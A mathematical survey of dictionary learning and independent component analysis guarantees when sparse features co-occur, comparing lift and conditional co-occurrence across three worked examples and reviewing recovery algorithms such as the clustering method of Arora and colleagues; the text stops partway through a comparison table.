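# Dictionary learning guarantees when sparse features do not occur independently

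## The recovery problem and how dependence between features is measured

Dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding, is the problem of finding a set of unknown directions given only data points that each combine a few of them. A small patch of a photograph may be the sum of a few edges. A language model's internal representation of a sentence may be the sum of a few directions for its topics and the names in it. The problem goes back to Olshausen and Field's work in the 1990s on how the visual cortex represents images. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) lists denoising, edge detection and super-resolution among its later uses. More recently, researchers who study language models have trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active units, in the hope that the units match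 the features that make up the model's representations.

Heuristic methods for this problem often work, but it is harder to prove that a method must find the true directions. Most such proofs assume that the features active in a data point are drawn from the full list at random, nearly independently of each other. Features in real data do not occur this way. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) examined which units of a sparse autoencoder were active on the same texts and found a hierarchy that runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A text about Coltrane is almost always about jazz too. This raises the question of how much dependence of this kind a recovery proof can allow.

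### The model

Each data point is a vector y in n-dimensional space, and

y = Ax.

The matrix A is the dictionary. Its m columns a₁, …, aₘ are the feature directions, each of length 1. The vector x holds one coefficient per feature, and at most k of these coefficients are nonzero. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds n, as it usually does in applications. The task is to recover A from many samples of y.

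No method can recover A completely. Hillar and Sommer (2011) explain why in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* For any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix D, Ax = (AD⁻¹Pᵀ)(PDx), and PDx is exactly as sparse as x. If the columns are fixed at length 1, the diagonal entries of D can still be +1 or −1, so "recovering the dictionary" means recovering it up to the order and signs of its columns.

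Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, model the random vector x as drawn in two steps. They first draw the support, the set of active features, from one distribution. They then draw a value for each active feature from another, the value distribution. Common choices for the values are +1 or −1 with equal probability, a Gaussian, or a symmetric distribution whose values have magnitude at least 1.

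All of these have random signs, so an active coefficient is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others. The proofs rely heavily on this. With random signs, the average of xᵢxⱼ is zero for any two different features, however strongly their supports depend on each other, so the dependence first appears in fourth-order averages such as that of xᵢ²xⱼ². In the model of Peng and colleagues, features take no negative values, so the average of xᵢxⱼ is positive if the two features ever occur together.

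### Two conditions on the dictionary

A dictionary is incoherent when every two columns have an inner product of at most μ/√n in absolute value, for some small μ. In 4,096 dimensions, this bound is μ/64. For a random dictionary, μ is of order √(log m). Proofs need incoherence to keep one feature from being mistaken for another. For example, Arora and colleagues take the inner product of two samples, which produces up to k² cross terms. If the samples have no common feature, their inner product stays near zero only if each of those terms is small.

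The restricted isometry property (RIP) goes back to Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. It holds at sparsity s with constant δ when

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most s nonzero entries. Proofs need it because, if it holds at sparsity 2k with δ below 1, two different k-sparse vectors can never produce the same y: their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and A would have to send it to zero.

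Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan explain that incoherence implies RIP up to a sparsity of order √n/μ, while random matrices satisfy RIP for sparsity almost proportional to n. Guarantees that rest on incoherence alone therefore tend to hold only up to about √n active features. Both conditions restrict only A, so they do not constrain which features occur together, which is a property of x.

### What a guarantee may claim

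An identifiability theorem establishes that the data determine the dictionary, but doesn't provide a way to find it. Hillar and Sommer proved one whose only condition on A is that it maps distinct k-sparse vectors to distinct images. With probability one, k + 1 random samples from each possible support are enough. For m = 10,000 and k = 20 there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ supports, so meeting this condition takes more than 8 × 10⁶² samples. If dependence between features prevents some supports from occurring, no number of samples will meet it.

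A polynomial-time guarantee supplies an algorithm and bounds both its running time and the number of samples it needs by a polynomial in n and m. This is a stronger conclusion than identifiability, and proofs of it usually rely on stronger assumptions. A limit on dependence in such a theorem may come from the algorithm, in which case a better algorithm could remove it, but no algorithm can recover a dictionary that is not identifiable.

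Peng and colleagues prove a different kind of result, which concerns every near-optimal solution of a training loss. They consider all dictionaries of a given size and sparsity whose average squared reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, and show that each must contain certain true features. The result applies to any training method that reaches such a low loss. The theorem does not establish that gradient descent does so; Peng and colleagues assume that a sparse autoencoder can achieve this in practice.

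### The baseline: independent supports

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient dictionary learning algorithm with a proof that it works. Their dictionary is square and invertible, so m = n. Each feature is active with probability θ, independently of the others, and its value comes from a symmetric distribution with light tails.

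Let Y be the matrix whose columns are the N samples, and X the matrix whose columns are their coefficient vectors, so that Y = AX. Row i of X then records the coefficient of feature i across all samples. Since A is invertible, the rows of Y and the rows of X span the same space, and the claim is that the rows of X are the sparsest vectors in it. A single row has about θN nonzero entries. A mixture of two rows is nonzero wherever either feature is active, cancellations aside. Independence enters here, because two independent features together cover about (2θ − θ²)N samples, nearly twice as many as one, which makes the mixture less sparse than a single row. Finding the sparsest vectors therefore recovers X, and then A. Spielman and colleagues used this argument to prove uniqueness from on the order of n log n samples. For very sparse data, seeing every feature at least once also takes that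 many samples, up to a constant factor.

Searching for the sparsest vector directly is a nonconvex problem, so their algorithm solves a linear program instead. It minimises the sum of absolute values of wᵀY subject to rᵀw = 1, where r is one of the samples or the sum of two. In the coordinates of the dictionary, r is a sparse vector b of coefficients, and the program returns the row of X that belongs to the largest entry of b, provided this entry is clearly larger than the next. Adding two samples helps because, when their supports overlap in exactly one feature, the coefficient of that feature can be clearly the largest even if all nonzero coefficients in the two samples have the same size.

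The limit on sparsity follows from a counting argument. The vector b involves about θn features, and at least one of them is active in at most about θ · θn · N of the N samples. The proof requires this number to be less than N/2, so θ must be below a constant times 1/√n, and the number of active features per sample must be below a constant times √n. The full theorem requires on the order of n² log² n samples. Spielman and colleagues also showed that the sparsity limit is nearly tight for this method, because the linear program fails with high probability once θ exceeds a large enough constant times √(log n / n).

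### Lift and conditional co-occurrence

Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and pᵢⱼ the probability that i and j are active together. Two numbers describe their dependence:

lift = pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ)

conditional co-occurrence of j given i = pᵢⱼ / pᵢ = lift × pⱼ

Lift is 1 under independence and is the same in both directions. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two features' frequencies. Conditional co-occurrence lies between 0 and 1 and may differ by direction.

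Whether a theorem limits lift or conditional co-occurrence matters a good deal. Arora and colleagues assume, among other things, that the probability of several features being active together is at most a constant multiple of the product of their separate probabilities. For two features, this limits lift. Peng and colleagues' basic theorem requires that whenever i is active, j is inactive with probability at least some fixed ρ, which limits conditional co-occurrence to 1 − ρ. For features of frequency 0.002, a lift of at most 10 means that each is active in at most 2 percent of the cases where the other is. Setting ρ = 0.1 allows 90 percent, a lift of 450. The gap widens as the dictionary grows, because at fixed k a constant lift corresponds to a conditional co-occurrence that shrinks like 1/m.

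### Three examples

Three small cases will serve to compare the conditions. All have m = 10,000 and k = 20.

In example (a), every feature is active with probability 0.002, independently of the rest. The number of active features has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Some papers instead draw a random set of exactly 20 features, which lowers the lift of every pair to 0.95, but this difference doesn't matter here.

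Example (b) changes one pair of features. Each feature is still active with probability 0.002, but when one is active, the other is active with probability c, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The two features are independent when c = 0.002.

Example (c) contains a family of one parent and two children. The parent has frequency 0.002 and each child has frequency 0.001. Exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and neither child is active without the parent. All features outside the pair or the family behave as in (a).

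| Example | Pair | Probability that both are active | Lift | Conditional co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | any two features | 0.000004 | 1 | 0.002 |
| (b) | the two linked features | 0.002c | 500c | c in both directions |
| (c) | parent and child | 0.001 | 500 | 1 from child to parent, 1/2 from parent to child |
| (c) | the two children | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A million samples would contain any given pair from (a) about four times, and the pair from (b) with c = 0.1 about two hundred times. The parent and child in (c) have the same lift, 500, as the pair in (b) with c = 1, where the two features always occur together. So lift alone cannot distinguish a parent and child from twins. Conditional co-occurrence can, because it is 1 in both directions only for the twins.

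We can try the sparsest-row argument of Spielman and colleagues on all three examples, with n = m = 10,000. Example (a) fits their model, and its 20 active features are well under √n = 100, although the theorem does not specify the constant multiplying √n.

Example (b) falls outside the theorem unless c = 0.002, but the idea behind the theorem still works for a range of larger c. If the values come from a continuous distribution, a mixture of the two linked rows has about 0.002(2 − c)N nonzero entries, which exceeds the 0.002N of a true row for every c below 1. If the values are +1 and −1, the sum of the two rows cancels in half of their shared samples, and the count drops to 0.002(2 − 1.5c)N. Once c passes 2/3, the sum is sparser than either true row, and the rule picks the wrong vectors. The tolerable amount of dependence therefore depends on the nonzero values as well as the supports.

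In example (c), with continuous values, the two child rows can still be identified by their sparsity, since each has only 0.001N nonzero entries. The parent's row cannot, because adding any multiple of a child's row to it leaves the count at 0.002N. Any theorem for hierarchical supports has to allow for this ambiguity. The algorithm's step of adding two samples also works less well, because two samples that share a child always share its parent too, so they never overlap in the child alone.

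### Why some limit is unavoidable

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, give a short argument that no theorem can allow every kind of dependence. Take the pair from example (b) with c = 1, and let the values be independent standard Gaussians g₁ and g₂. Suppose for simplicity that the columns a₁ and a₂ are orthogonal. Whenever the pair is active it contributes g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to the sample. Now turn both columns by an angle φ in the plane that they span:

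a₁′ = cos φ · a₁ + sin φ · a₂

a₂′ = −sin φ · a₁ + cos φ · a₂

With the new columns the contribution is g₁a₁′ + g₂a₂′. Collecting terms gives a₁ the coefficient g₁ cos φ − g₂ sin φ and a₂ the coefficient g₁ sin φ + g₂ cos φ. These are again two independent standard Gaussians, because the distribution of a Gaussian pair looks the same from every angle. The samples have exactly the same distribution for every φ. Infinitely many of them would reveal the plane and nothing about where in it the two features point. (If the columns are not quite orthogonal, the turned ones differ slightly from length 1, and a change in the variance of the values makes up for it.)

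The problem can remain even when the value distribution lacks this perfect symmetry. Suppose each value is +1 or −1. The pair then contributes ±(a₁ + a₂) half of the time and ±(a₁ − a₂) the other half. A dictionary with the columns (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 produces the same data with one active feature instead of two. Knowing that every value has size 1 would be enough to rule out this dictionary, but a method that favors sparse representations would choose it. Peng and colleagues, whose features have neither random signs nor Gaussian values, also observe that nothing can separate two features that always occur together.

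The rotation argument rules out recovery only when c = 1. For any smaller c, some samples contain one feature of the pair without the other, and rotated columns would generate different data. At c = 0.99, however, only one activation in a hundred helps distinguish the true columns from rotated ones.

The argument does not apply to example (c), because the parent occurs without a given child in half of its samples and the two therefore never become twins. But the child never occurs without its parent, so the condition that Peng and colleagues place on their basic theorem fails for the family at every value of ρ.

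## Independent component analysis and fourth-moment tensors: how dependence misleads them

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from the same equation, y = Ax, but does not use sparsity. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) gives the example of separating drums, guitar and applause using several recordings of a live concert, each of which mixes all three. Comon proved in 1994 that the sources can be recovered when A is square and invertible, the coefficients are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Two Gaussian coefficients would bring back the rotation problem of the previous section.

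ICA does not rely on zero coefficients, so it has no √n limit on the number of active features. It relies entirely on independence instead, and the effects of dependence appear in the fourth moments of the data.

### The fourth cumulant of sparse data

ICA methods usually begin by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that its covariance matrix is the identity. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, whitening turns a square dictionary into one with orthonormal columns, and only a rotation remains unknown. Random signs keep the coefficients uncorrelated even when their supports are dependent, so this step still works. But whitening uses all the information in the second moments, and the third moments are all zero when the values are symmetric, so ICA methods must find the rotation from the fourth moments.

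The fourth cumulant of four mean-zero variables is

cum(a, b, c, d) = E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc].

The fourth-order cumulant of four variables is zero if the variables are jointly Gaussian, or if they split into two groups that are independent of each other. The cumulants for all choices of four coordinates form a four-dimensional table called the fourth-order cumulant tensor.

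For sparse coefficients with values +1 and −1 and random signs, the entries are easy to find. The square of xᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise, so both its second and its fourth moment equal pᵢ. This gives

cum(xᵢ, xᵢ, xᵢ, xᵢ) = pᵢ − 3pᵢ²

cum(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ) = pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ.

Every entry in which some feature appears an odd number of times is zero, because its positive and negative values cancel. The fourth cumulant of the data in a direction u is therefore

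Σᵢ (pᵢ − 3pᵢ²)⟨u, aᵢ⟩⁴ + 6 Σᵢ<ⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)⟨u, aᵢ⟩²⟨u, aⱼ⟩².

If the features are independent, every term of the second sum is zero, and the tensor is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each column. A rank-one term is a table whose entries are products of the entries of a single vector. Tensor methods for topic models use the same kind of decomposition.

For a square dictionary with orthonormal columns, the squares ⟨u, aᵢ⟩² add up to 1, so we can regard them as weights that u distributes over the columns. The first sum adds up the squares of these weights, multiplied by positive numbers if every pᵢ is below 1/3. Such a sum has a local maximum only where all the weight is on one column. A method that climbs from any starting direction to the nearest maximum therefore ends at a true column. (A feature active in exactly a third of the samples has a fourth cumulant of zero, and this method can't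 see it.)

When features are dependent, the second sum is no longer zero. A single feature with a frequency of 0.002 has an entry of 0.001988. For the linked pair in example (b), the pair entry is 0.000196 at c = 0.1. In example (c), the entry for the parent and a child is 0.000998, slightly larger than the child's own entry of 0.000997.

Some dependence is harmless. If each support is a random set of exactly 20 features, every pair has the same entry, about −0.0000002. The second sum then only adds a constant and slightly rescales the first, which does not move the maxima.

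### When the maxima move

How large can the entry of a single pair become before it misleads the method? The following calculation does not come from a published theorem, but it needs only a few lines. Take example (b) with orthonormal columns a₁ and a₂, values of +1 and −1, and a unit vector u in their plane with coordinates u₁ and u₂. The other features contribute nothing in this plane, so

E⟨u, y⟩⁴ = p(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴) + 6pᵢⱼu₁²u₂² = p + (6pᵢⱼ − 2p)u₁²u₂².

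The second step uses u₁² + u₂² = 1. The two frequencies are equal, so the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, and the fourth cumulant therefore differs from this moment only by a constant.

The product u₁²u₂² is zero at the true columns and largest halfway between them, so the location of the fourth moment's maxima depends on the sign of 6pᵢⱼ − 2p. When the conditional co-occurrence c = pᵢⱼ/p is below 1/3, the sign is negative and the maxima are the true columns. At c = 1/3 the fourth moment is the same in all directions, so it can't show where in the plane the features lie. Above 1/3 the maxima are (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and the true columns are minima. More data makes this error more certain, because even the exact moments have their maxima in the wrong directions.

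At a frequency of 0.002, c = 1/3 corresponds to a lift of 167, so the fourth moment tolerates a good deal of dependence by that measure, though less than the sparsest-row rule does. At c = 0.5, half of each feature's activations occur without the other feature. That is plenty for a method that counts zeros to tell the two apart, but the fourth moment already favors their sum and difference.

Higher moments make this worse. The same steps for the sixth moment give

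E⟨u, y⟩⁶ = p + (15pᵢⱼ − 3p)u₁²u₂²,

which puts the threshold at 1/5. When both features are active with the same sign, the sample has an inner product of √2 with the direction halfway between them, against 1 with either true column, and a higher power enlarges this advantage. The table compares a true column with the sum and difference for values of +1 and −1.

| What the method looks for | True columns win while c is below |
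|---|---|
| Fewest nonzero entries | 2/3 |
| Largest fourth moment | 1/3 |
| Largest sixth moment | 1/5 |
| Largest eighth moment | 1/9 |

For the eighth moment, the true columns remain local maxima up to 1/7, so between 1/9 and 1/7 the outcome depends on where the search starts. Barak and colleagues combine high-order moments with semidefinite programming, and their method also needs a condition on how features occur together.

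The threshold depends on the values too. With Gaussian values of variance 1, the fourth moment of an active coefficient is 3 instead of 1, and the result becomes

E⟨u, y⟩⁴ = 3p − 6p(1 − c)u₁²u₂².

The true columns are now the maxima for every c below 1. At c = 1 the fourth moment is the same in every direction, as the rotation argument in the previous section implies. For other symmetric values, the threshold is their fourth moment divided by three times the square of their second moment, which is 0.6 for values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Coefficients of nearly constant size are the hardest case for this method, and many theorems about dictionary learning use them as their standard example.

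### A parent with its children

When features have unequal frequencies, the comparison must account for whitening, which divides each coefficient by its standard deviation (√pᵢ for values of +1 and −1). From the column of feature i, moving a small amount of weight to the column of feature j lowers the fourth moment only if i is active in less than a third of the samples that contain j. The threshold is the same as before, but the condition can now hold from i to j and fail from j to i.

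In example (c), the fourth moment is largest at mixtures with one third of the weight on the parent and two thirds on a child. Undoing the whitening turns each mixture into the plain sum or difference of the parent's and that child's columns. The three features therefore produce four maxima, one sum and one difference for each child, and none of them is a feature. The parent's column is not a maximum because the parent is active whenever a child is, and the children's columns are not maxima because each child is active in half of the parent's samples.

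More children would help. If the parent had four equally frequent children, each would be active in a quarter of the parent's samples. The children's columns would then be maxima again, but the parent's column still would not be. A method that finds columns one at a time, each orthogonal to those already found, would still find the parent after removing all of its children. With Gaussian values, this also works for two children. The sparsest-row argument has the same asymmetry between parent and children.

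### How much independence the published methods need

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier ICA algorithms require three-wise independent supports when the dictionary has no more columns than dimensions. This means that the probability of any three features being active together is exactly the product of their separate probabilities. For overcomplete dictionaries, the same must hold for any four features. Example (a) satisfies both conditions. Example (b) fails both unless c = 0.002, because adding a third, unrelated feature to the linked pair does not remove the pair's excess co-occurrence. Example (c) also fails both.

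These conditions are stricter than necessary for the fourth cumulant. With random signs, its only off-diagonal entries that can be nonzero involve pairs, so it is diagonal if every pair of supports is independent. The calculation above also shows that the maxima can persist at a lift of more than 100. Neither result is a guarantee for a dictionary with thousands of linked pairs, because their effects can add up.

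Arora and colleagues' algorithm can replace these equalities with upper bounds because it relies on sparsity. They point out that sparsity also allows almost exact recovery from noiseless data, with a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. They consider such a guarantee impossible for ICA without sparsity, where the estimate is only as good as the estimated moments.

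Averaging over all samples has a more general weakness. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan note that spectral and tensor methods extract columns from aggregate moments, so if most samples have badly chosen supports, they can overwhelm the rest. For example, a million samples in which two features occur independently would be enough to tell the features apart. Adding many more in which the features always occur together raises c towards 1 and moves the maxima, even though the original million are still in the data.

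### Weaker conditions on the cumulants

When supports depend on each other, it is still true that only tensor entries in which every feature appears an even number of times can differ from zero. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, asked whether this pattern of zeros alone can determine A. They had in mind a different kind of dependence, such as that between the returns of different stocks, which may be uncorrelated and still become volatile at the same time. But random signs with arbitrary supports produce the same zeros.

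Their proof uses symmetry. The pattern means that flipping the sign of any single coefficient leaves the tensor unchanged. If a rotated set of axes also shows the pattern, flipping the sign along any one of those axes must leave the tensor unchanged too. So if the tensor's only symmetries are sign flips along the true axes, each rotated axis must be a true one.

Mesters and Zwiernik guarantee this with an extra condition. They sum the fourth moments E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] of the whitened coefficients over all i, including i = j, and require a different total for every feature j. When the nonzero coefficients are +1 or −1 before whitening, this total is 1/pⱼ plus the sum of j's lifts with all other features. The condition places no upper limit on dependence.

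All three examples contain ties. In (a), every feature has the same total. In (b), the two linked features have the same frequency and the same lifts. In (c), the parent gets 500 from its own frequency and 500 from each of its two children, while a child gets 1,000 from its own frequency and 500 from the parent. Both come to 1,500, and the remaining features add the same amount to each.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that cumulants identify a square dictionary for almost all distributions with pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of another. Random signs ensure this for any supports, because even if xⱼ shows that feature i is probably active, xᵢ is still equally likely to be positive or negative. If the expected value of even one coefficient depends on one other, cumulants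 no longer identify the dictionary in general.

In the model of Peng and colleagues, features take no negative values. If two features tend to occur together, the presence of one therefore raises the expected value of the other, and the theorem does not apply. The coefficients are also correlated, so whitening no longer makes the columns orthogonal.

For fourth cumulants with the pattern that mean independence produces, Ribot and colleagues also show that the true axes are the only possible ones if and only if no two whitened coefficients have the same fourth cumulant. For values of +1 and −1, this means that no two features may have the same frequency. In example (c), the parent's fourth cumulant now differs from its children's, and only the children have the same one. In example (b), the two linked features still have the same fourth cumulant.

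Higher cumulants cannot resolve the ambiguity in this second case either. Exchanging the two linked features changes the sign of x₁ − x₂ and leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and the data look the same afterward. The difference is therefore as likely to be positive as negative whatever the sum is. By the same argument, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the difference is, so the two are also mean independent. Ribot and colleagues give the simplest example, a uniform distribution on a square, whose coordinates remain mean independent after a 45-degree rotation.

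When two sets of axes tie, choosing the one with the larger fourth moment would be correct for two siblings that never occur together, but wrong for a linked pair with c above 1/3. Their proof also includes the flat case from the pair calculation, where every rotation in the plane of two features fits equally well. This happens when the two features' whitened cumulants are equal and each is three times their pair entry. For values of +1 and −1, that occurs exactly at c = 1/3.

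Real features rarely have exactly equal frequencies, but near ties are still a problem. The sum and difference of two features with similar frequencies almost fit the pattern, and the sample must be large enough to detect a small difference between two fourth cumulants. A dictionary with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, many of which will have similar frequencies.

### What the simulations show

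Mesters and Zwiernik simulated two components that share a random scale, with 200 samples per dataset, and measured the error in each method's estimates, where 0 is perfect. When the values had two well-separated peaks, six ICA methods had average errors between 0.42 and 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the method based on even-index patterns. Its advantage was smaller with heavy-tailed values. More samples reduced its error but not that of FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, as one would expect of a method that estimates the wrong quantity.

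Ribot and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a million samples from two sources, increasing the dependence step by step. The ICA methods recovered the sources when they were nearly independent but failed once the dependence passed a certain level. A method that enforced only the weaker pattern recovered them at every level. To explain the failures, Ribot and colleagues show that the true columns are always stationary points of a common ICA objective, and describe these points as local maxima that a distant maximum may exceed. For an equal-frequency pair, however, the calculation above shows that the true columns are local maxima only up to c = 1/3. Beyond that, starting the search close to them would not help.

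The weaker condition makes the computation much harder. Ribot and colleagues' method searches over all rotations by gradient descent and has to restart from many random positions. With 25 restarts, it failed in five or more dimensions, and they estimate that the number of restarts needed grows like 10ⁿ⁻² in n dimensions. They reduced a 64-electrode recording of brain activity to five dimensions before applying the method. It fitted the weaker pattern better than standard ICA did, but the true sources in such data are unknown, so the better fit does not prove that the method recovered them. The method is infeasible for language models, which have thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows that the sources are identifiable, but no efficient algorithm for finding them under the weaker condition is known yet.

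### Recovering groups instead of features

Another option is to give up on separating features that depend on each other. Independent subspace analysis, which Garrote-López and Stephenson trace to Cardoso, divides the coefficients into groups. It assumes that the groups are independent of each other but makes no assumption about the coefficients within a group. It can recover only the space that each group's columns span.

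In example (b), this gives the plane of a₁ and a₂ for every value of c, even for Gaussian twins. In example (c), it gives the three-dimensional space of the family. This may be enough for some purposes, such as removing everything related to the family from a data point, which doesn't require knowing which direction is the parent. It is also a useful first step, because a search for sparse directions within a plane is a search over a single angle.

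The groups are hard to choose. Garrote-López and Stephenson explain that without restrictions on group sizes the method gives no information, because all coefficients together always form one valid group. Their variant adds independence conditions inside the groups to recover more. In real data, small independent groups may not exist. Coltrane depends on jazz and jazz depends on music, but music also occurs more often with concerts, films and cities than chance would predict. If such links connect most features, no group smaller than the whole dictionary may be independent of the rest.

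### Overcomplete dictionaries

All of these repairs assume that A is square and invertible, because they use whitening to reduce the problem to a rotation. This reduction works only because n columns in n dimensions can be made orthogonal. More than n columns cannot all be orthogonal, so the arguments about rotated axes do not apply in the overcomplete case. The cumulant formula still holds there, with the same pair entries, but its maxima may not be true columns, even when the features are independent.

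*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives an exact condition for an overcomplete dictionary to be identifiable when the coefficients are fully independent. It uses this condition to derive how many sources a typical dictionary can have for a given number of dimensions, and provides an algorithm. Ribot and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the coefficients are dependent and the number of sources differs from the number of dimensions. A language model's features fall under this open problem if they are both overcomplete and dependent.

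## Clustering samples that share a feature: bounded co-occurrence in the first overcomplete guarantees

In 2013, two groups independently gave the first polynomial-time guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries: Arora and colleagues, and Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. Neither method uses whitening or fourth moments. We could work out either the dictionary or the active features in each sample if we knew the other, but we start with neither. Popular heuristics such as K-SVD alternate between estimating the two, so a bad first guess can produce a wrong answer. The 2013 algorithms avoid that guess by identifying which samples share a feature before estimating any feature's direction.

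The samples in which feature i is active form its cluster. Each sample belongs to up to k clusters, one for each of its active features, so the clusters overlap. Arora and colleagues' algorithm finds the clusters, computes one dictionary column from each, and refines the columns. Its guarantee assumes limited dependence between features, mainly because the clusters must remain distinguishable.

### Which samples share a feature

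The inner product of two samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ is

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σₚ Σ_q xₚ x′_q ⟨aₚ, a_q⟩,

where p runs over the active features of the first sample and q over those of the second. Take values of +1 and −1. If the samples share exactly one feature, one term is +1 or −1 and the rest are small. If they share none, all of the up to k² terms are small, at most μ/√n each. The algorithm joins two samples by an edge when the absolute value of their inner product exceeds 1/2.

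For this to work, the small terms must not add up to 1/2. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to k²μ/√n, which limits k to about n^(1/4)/√(2μ). With random signs, most of the sum cancels, and its standard deviation is at most kμ/√n. But the algorithm compares millions of pairs, so it needs a guarantee that large deviations are extremely rare. The Hanson-Wright inequality provides one. For a vector z of independent, light-tailed variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a symmetric matrix M,

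Pr[|zᵀMz − tr M| > t] ≤ 2 exp(−c₀ min(t²/‖M‖_F², t/‖M‖)).

Here c₀ is a constant, ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Arora and colleagues let z contain the nonzero values of both samples. M contains half of each inner product between a column from the first support and one from the second, so zᵀMz equals ⟨y, y′⟩. If the supports are disjoint, M has trace zero and both its norms are at most μk/√(2n). Setting t = 1/2 then shows that false edges are very unlikely when k is below a small constant times √n/(μ log n).

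This step allows any dependence between features because it takes the two supports as given and uses only the random signs of the values.

The result is asymptotic and can be far from holding at moderate sizes. For k = 20 and a random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two disjoint samples has a standard deviation of about 0.31. About 11 percent of disjoint pairs would therefore exceed 1/2 by chance, while only 4 percent of pairs in example (a) share a feature. The three examples can be used to test the theorems' co-occurrence requirements, but they are too small to meet the formal sparsity limits.

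The graph also lacks some true edges. When two samples share two features, the corresponding terms in their inner product may be +1 and −1, which cancel. Moitra's slides, *New Algorithms for Dictionary Learning*, therefore treat a large inner product as "yes" and a small one as "maybe".

### Which feature they share

An edge doesn't show which feature two samples have in common. If sample 1 shares jazz with sample 2 and cooking with sample 3, it has edges to both even though no feature occurs in all three. To detect such cases, the algorithm counts how many other samples have edges to all three.

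Suppose first that all three samples contain feature i. A new sample contains i with probability about k/m, and if it shares nothing else with the three, it has an edge to each. The three samples contain up to 3k other features. The proof assumes a bound on pairs of features, namely that no feature raises the probability of another by more than a constant factor. A new sample that contains i then also contains at least one of the other features with probability at most of order k²/m. This is small when k is well below √m, so a new sample is a common neighbor of the three with probability at least k/(2m).

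If no feature occurs in all three samples, a common neighbor needs at least two features to share one with each of them. It can contain a separate feature from each sample, which has probability at most of order k⁶/m³. Or it can contain one feature that two of the samples share and another from the third, which has probability of order k³/m² for each shared feature. The first bound requires that three features rarely occur together, and the second requires that two rarely do. Both probabilities must be much smaller than k/m, which for k⁶/m³ means that k must be well below m^(2/5).

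In example (a), a new sample is a common neighbor with probability 0.0018 if the three samples share a feature. If the first sample instead shares one feature with the second and a different one with the third, the probability is about 0.0002. The counts of common neighbors differ by a factor of eight, although m^(2/5) is only 40.

The algorithm then repeats the following steps about m log² m times. It picks a random edge between samples u and v, and collects every sample w for which u, v and w have enough common neighbors. If u and v share only feature i, the collected set is the cluster of i, and Arora and colleagues call u and v an identifying pair for i. If u and v share two features, the set contains both clusters. The algorithm therefore deletes any set whose u and v also lie in a strictly smaller one. The threshold is a tenth of the expected cluster size. (This suits large dictionaries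 and would be slightly too low for m = 10,000.)

Counting the common neighbors of more samples allows more active features per sample. Even if ℓ samples have no feature common to all of them, another sample can neighbor them all by sharing a different feature with each, with probability of order (k²/m)^ℓ. This is below k/m when k is below m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)), which is m^(3/7) for ℓ = 4 and approaches √m as ℓ grows. If the common neighbor shares fewer than ℓ features with the samples, at least one of these features must belong to two of the samples. There are few such combinations because two samples share few features.

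Bounds on triples alone don't rule out pairs of samples with a large overlap. Arora and colleagues show that such pairs are rare, and to handle them they add a trimming step that removes samples with too few edges into the collected set.

### From clusters to columns

The average of a cluster is close to zero because its feature is negative in half of the samples, so the algorithm must first separate the two halves. If two samples share only feature i, the sign of their inner product shows whether xᵢ has the same sign in both. This sign is unreliable for pairs that share a second feature, so the algorithm compares each of them with a third sample instead. This requires a sample's other clusters to cover only a small part of cluster i, which the proof shows by using the bound on pairs again. The average of one half then points along aᵢ, because the other features cancel.

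Alternatively, the algorithm can take the top singular vector of the cluster, the direction in which its samples vary most. Feature i is active in all of these samples and each other feature in only a fraction of about k/m, so this direction is close to aᵢ. The error is of order μk/√n or √(k/m), whichever is larger, and does not shrink with more samples. But this method also works when active coefficients have a nonzero mean.

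Refinement begins once every column is within 1/(100k) of its true value. The algorithm uses the current columns to determine each sample's support and estimate its coefficients. For each feature, it takes the samples that contain it, subtracts the estimated contributions of the other features, and averages what remains. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor. The proof relies on two random samples from a cluster sharing no other feature with probability at least two thirds.

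### The two classes

Arora and colleagues state two theorems, each for a different class of distributions on x. In both classes, every feature occurs with frequency of order k/m, though the constant may differ between features. In class Γ, values have mean zero and are independent given the support. In class D, values may have any sign and may depend on each other. In the table, C is a constant and δ is the desired error of each column.

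| | Class Γ | Class D |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero values | size between 1 and C, mean zero, independent | size between 1 and C, otherwise free |
| Lift of a pair | at most a constant | at most n^ε |
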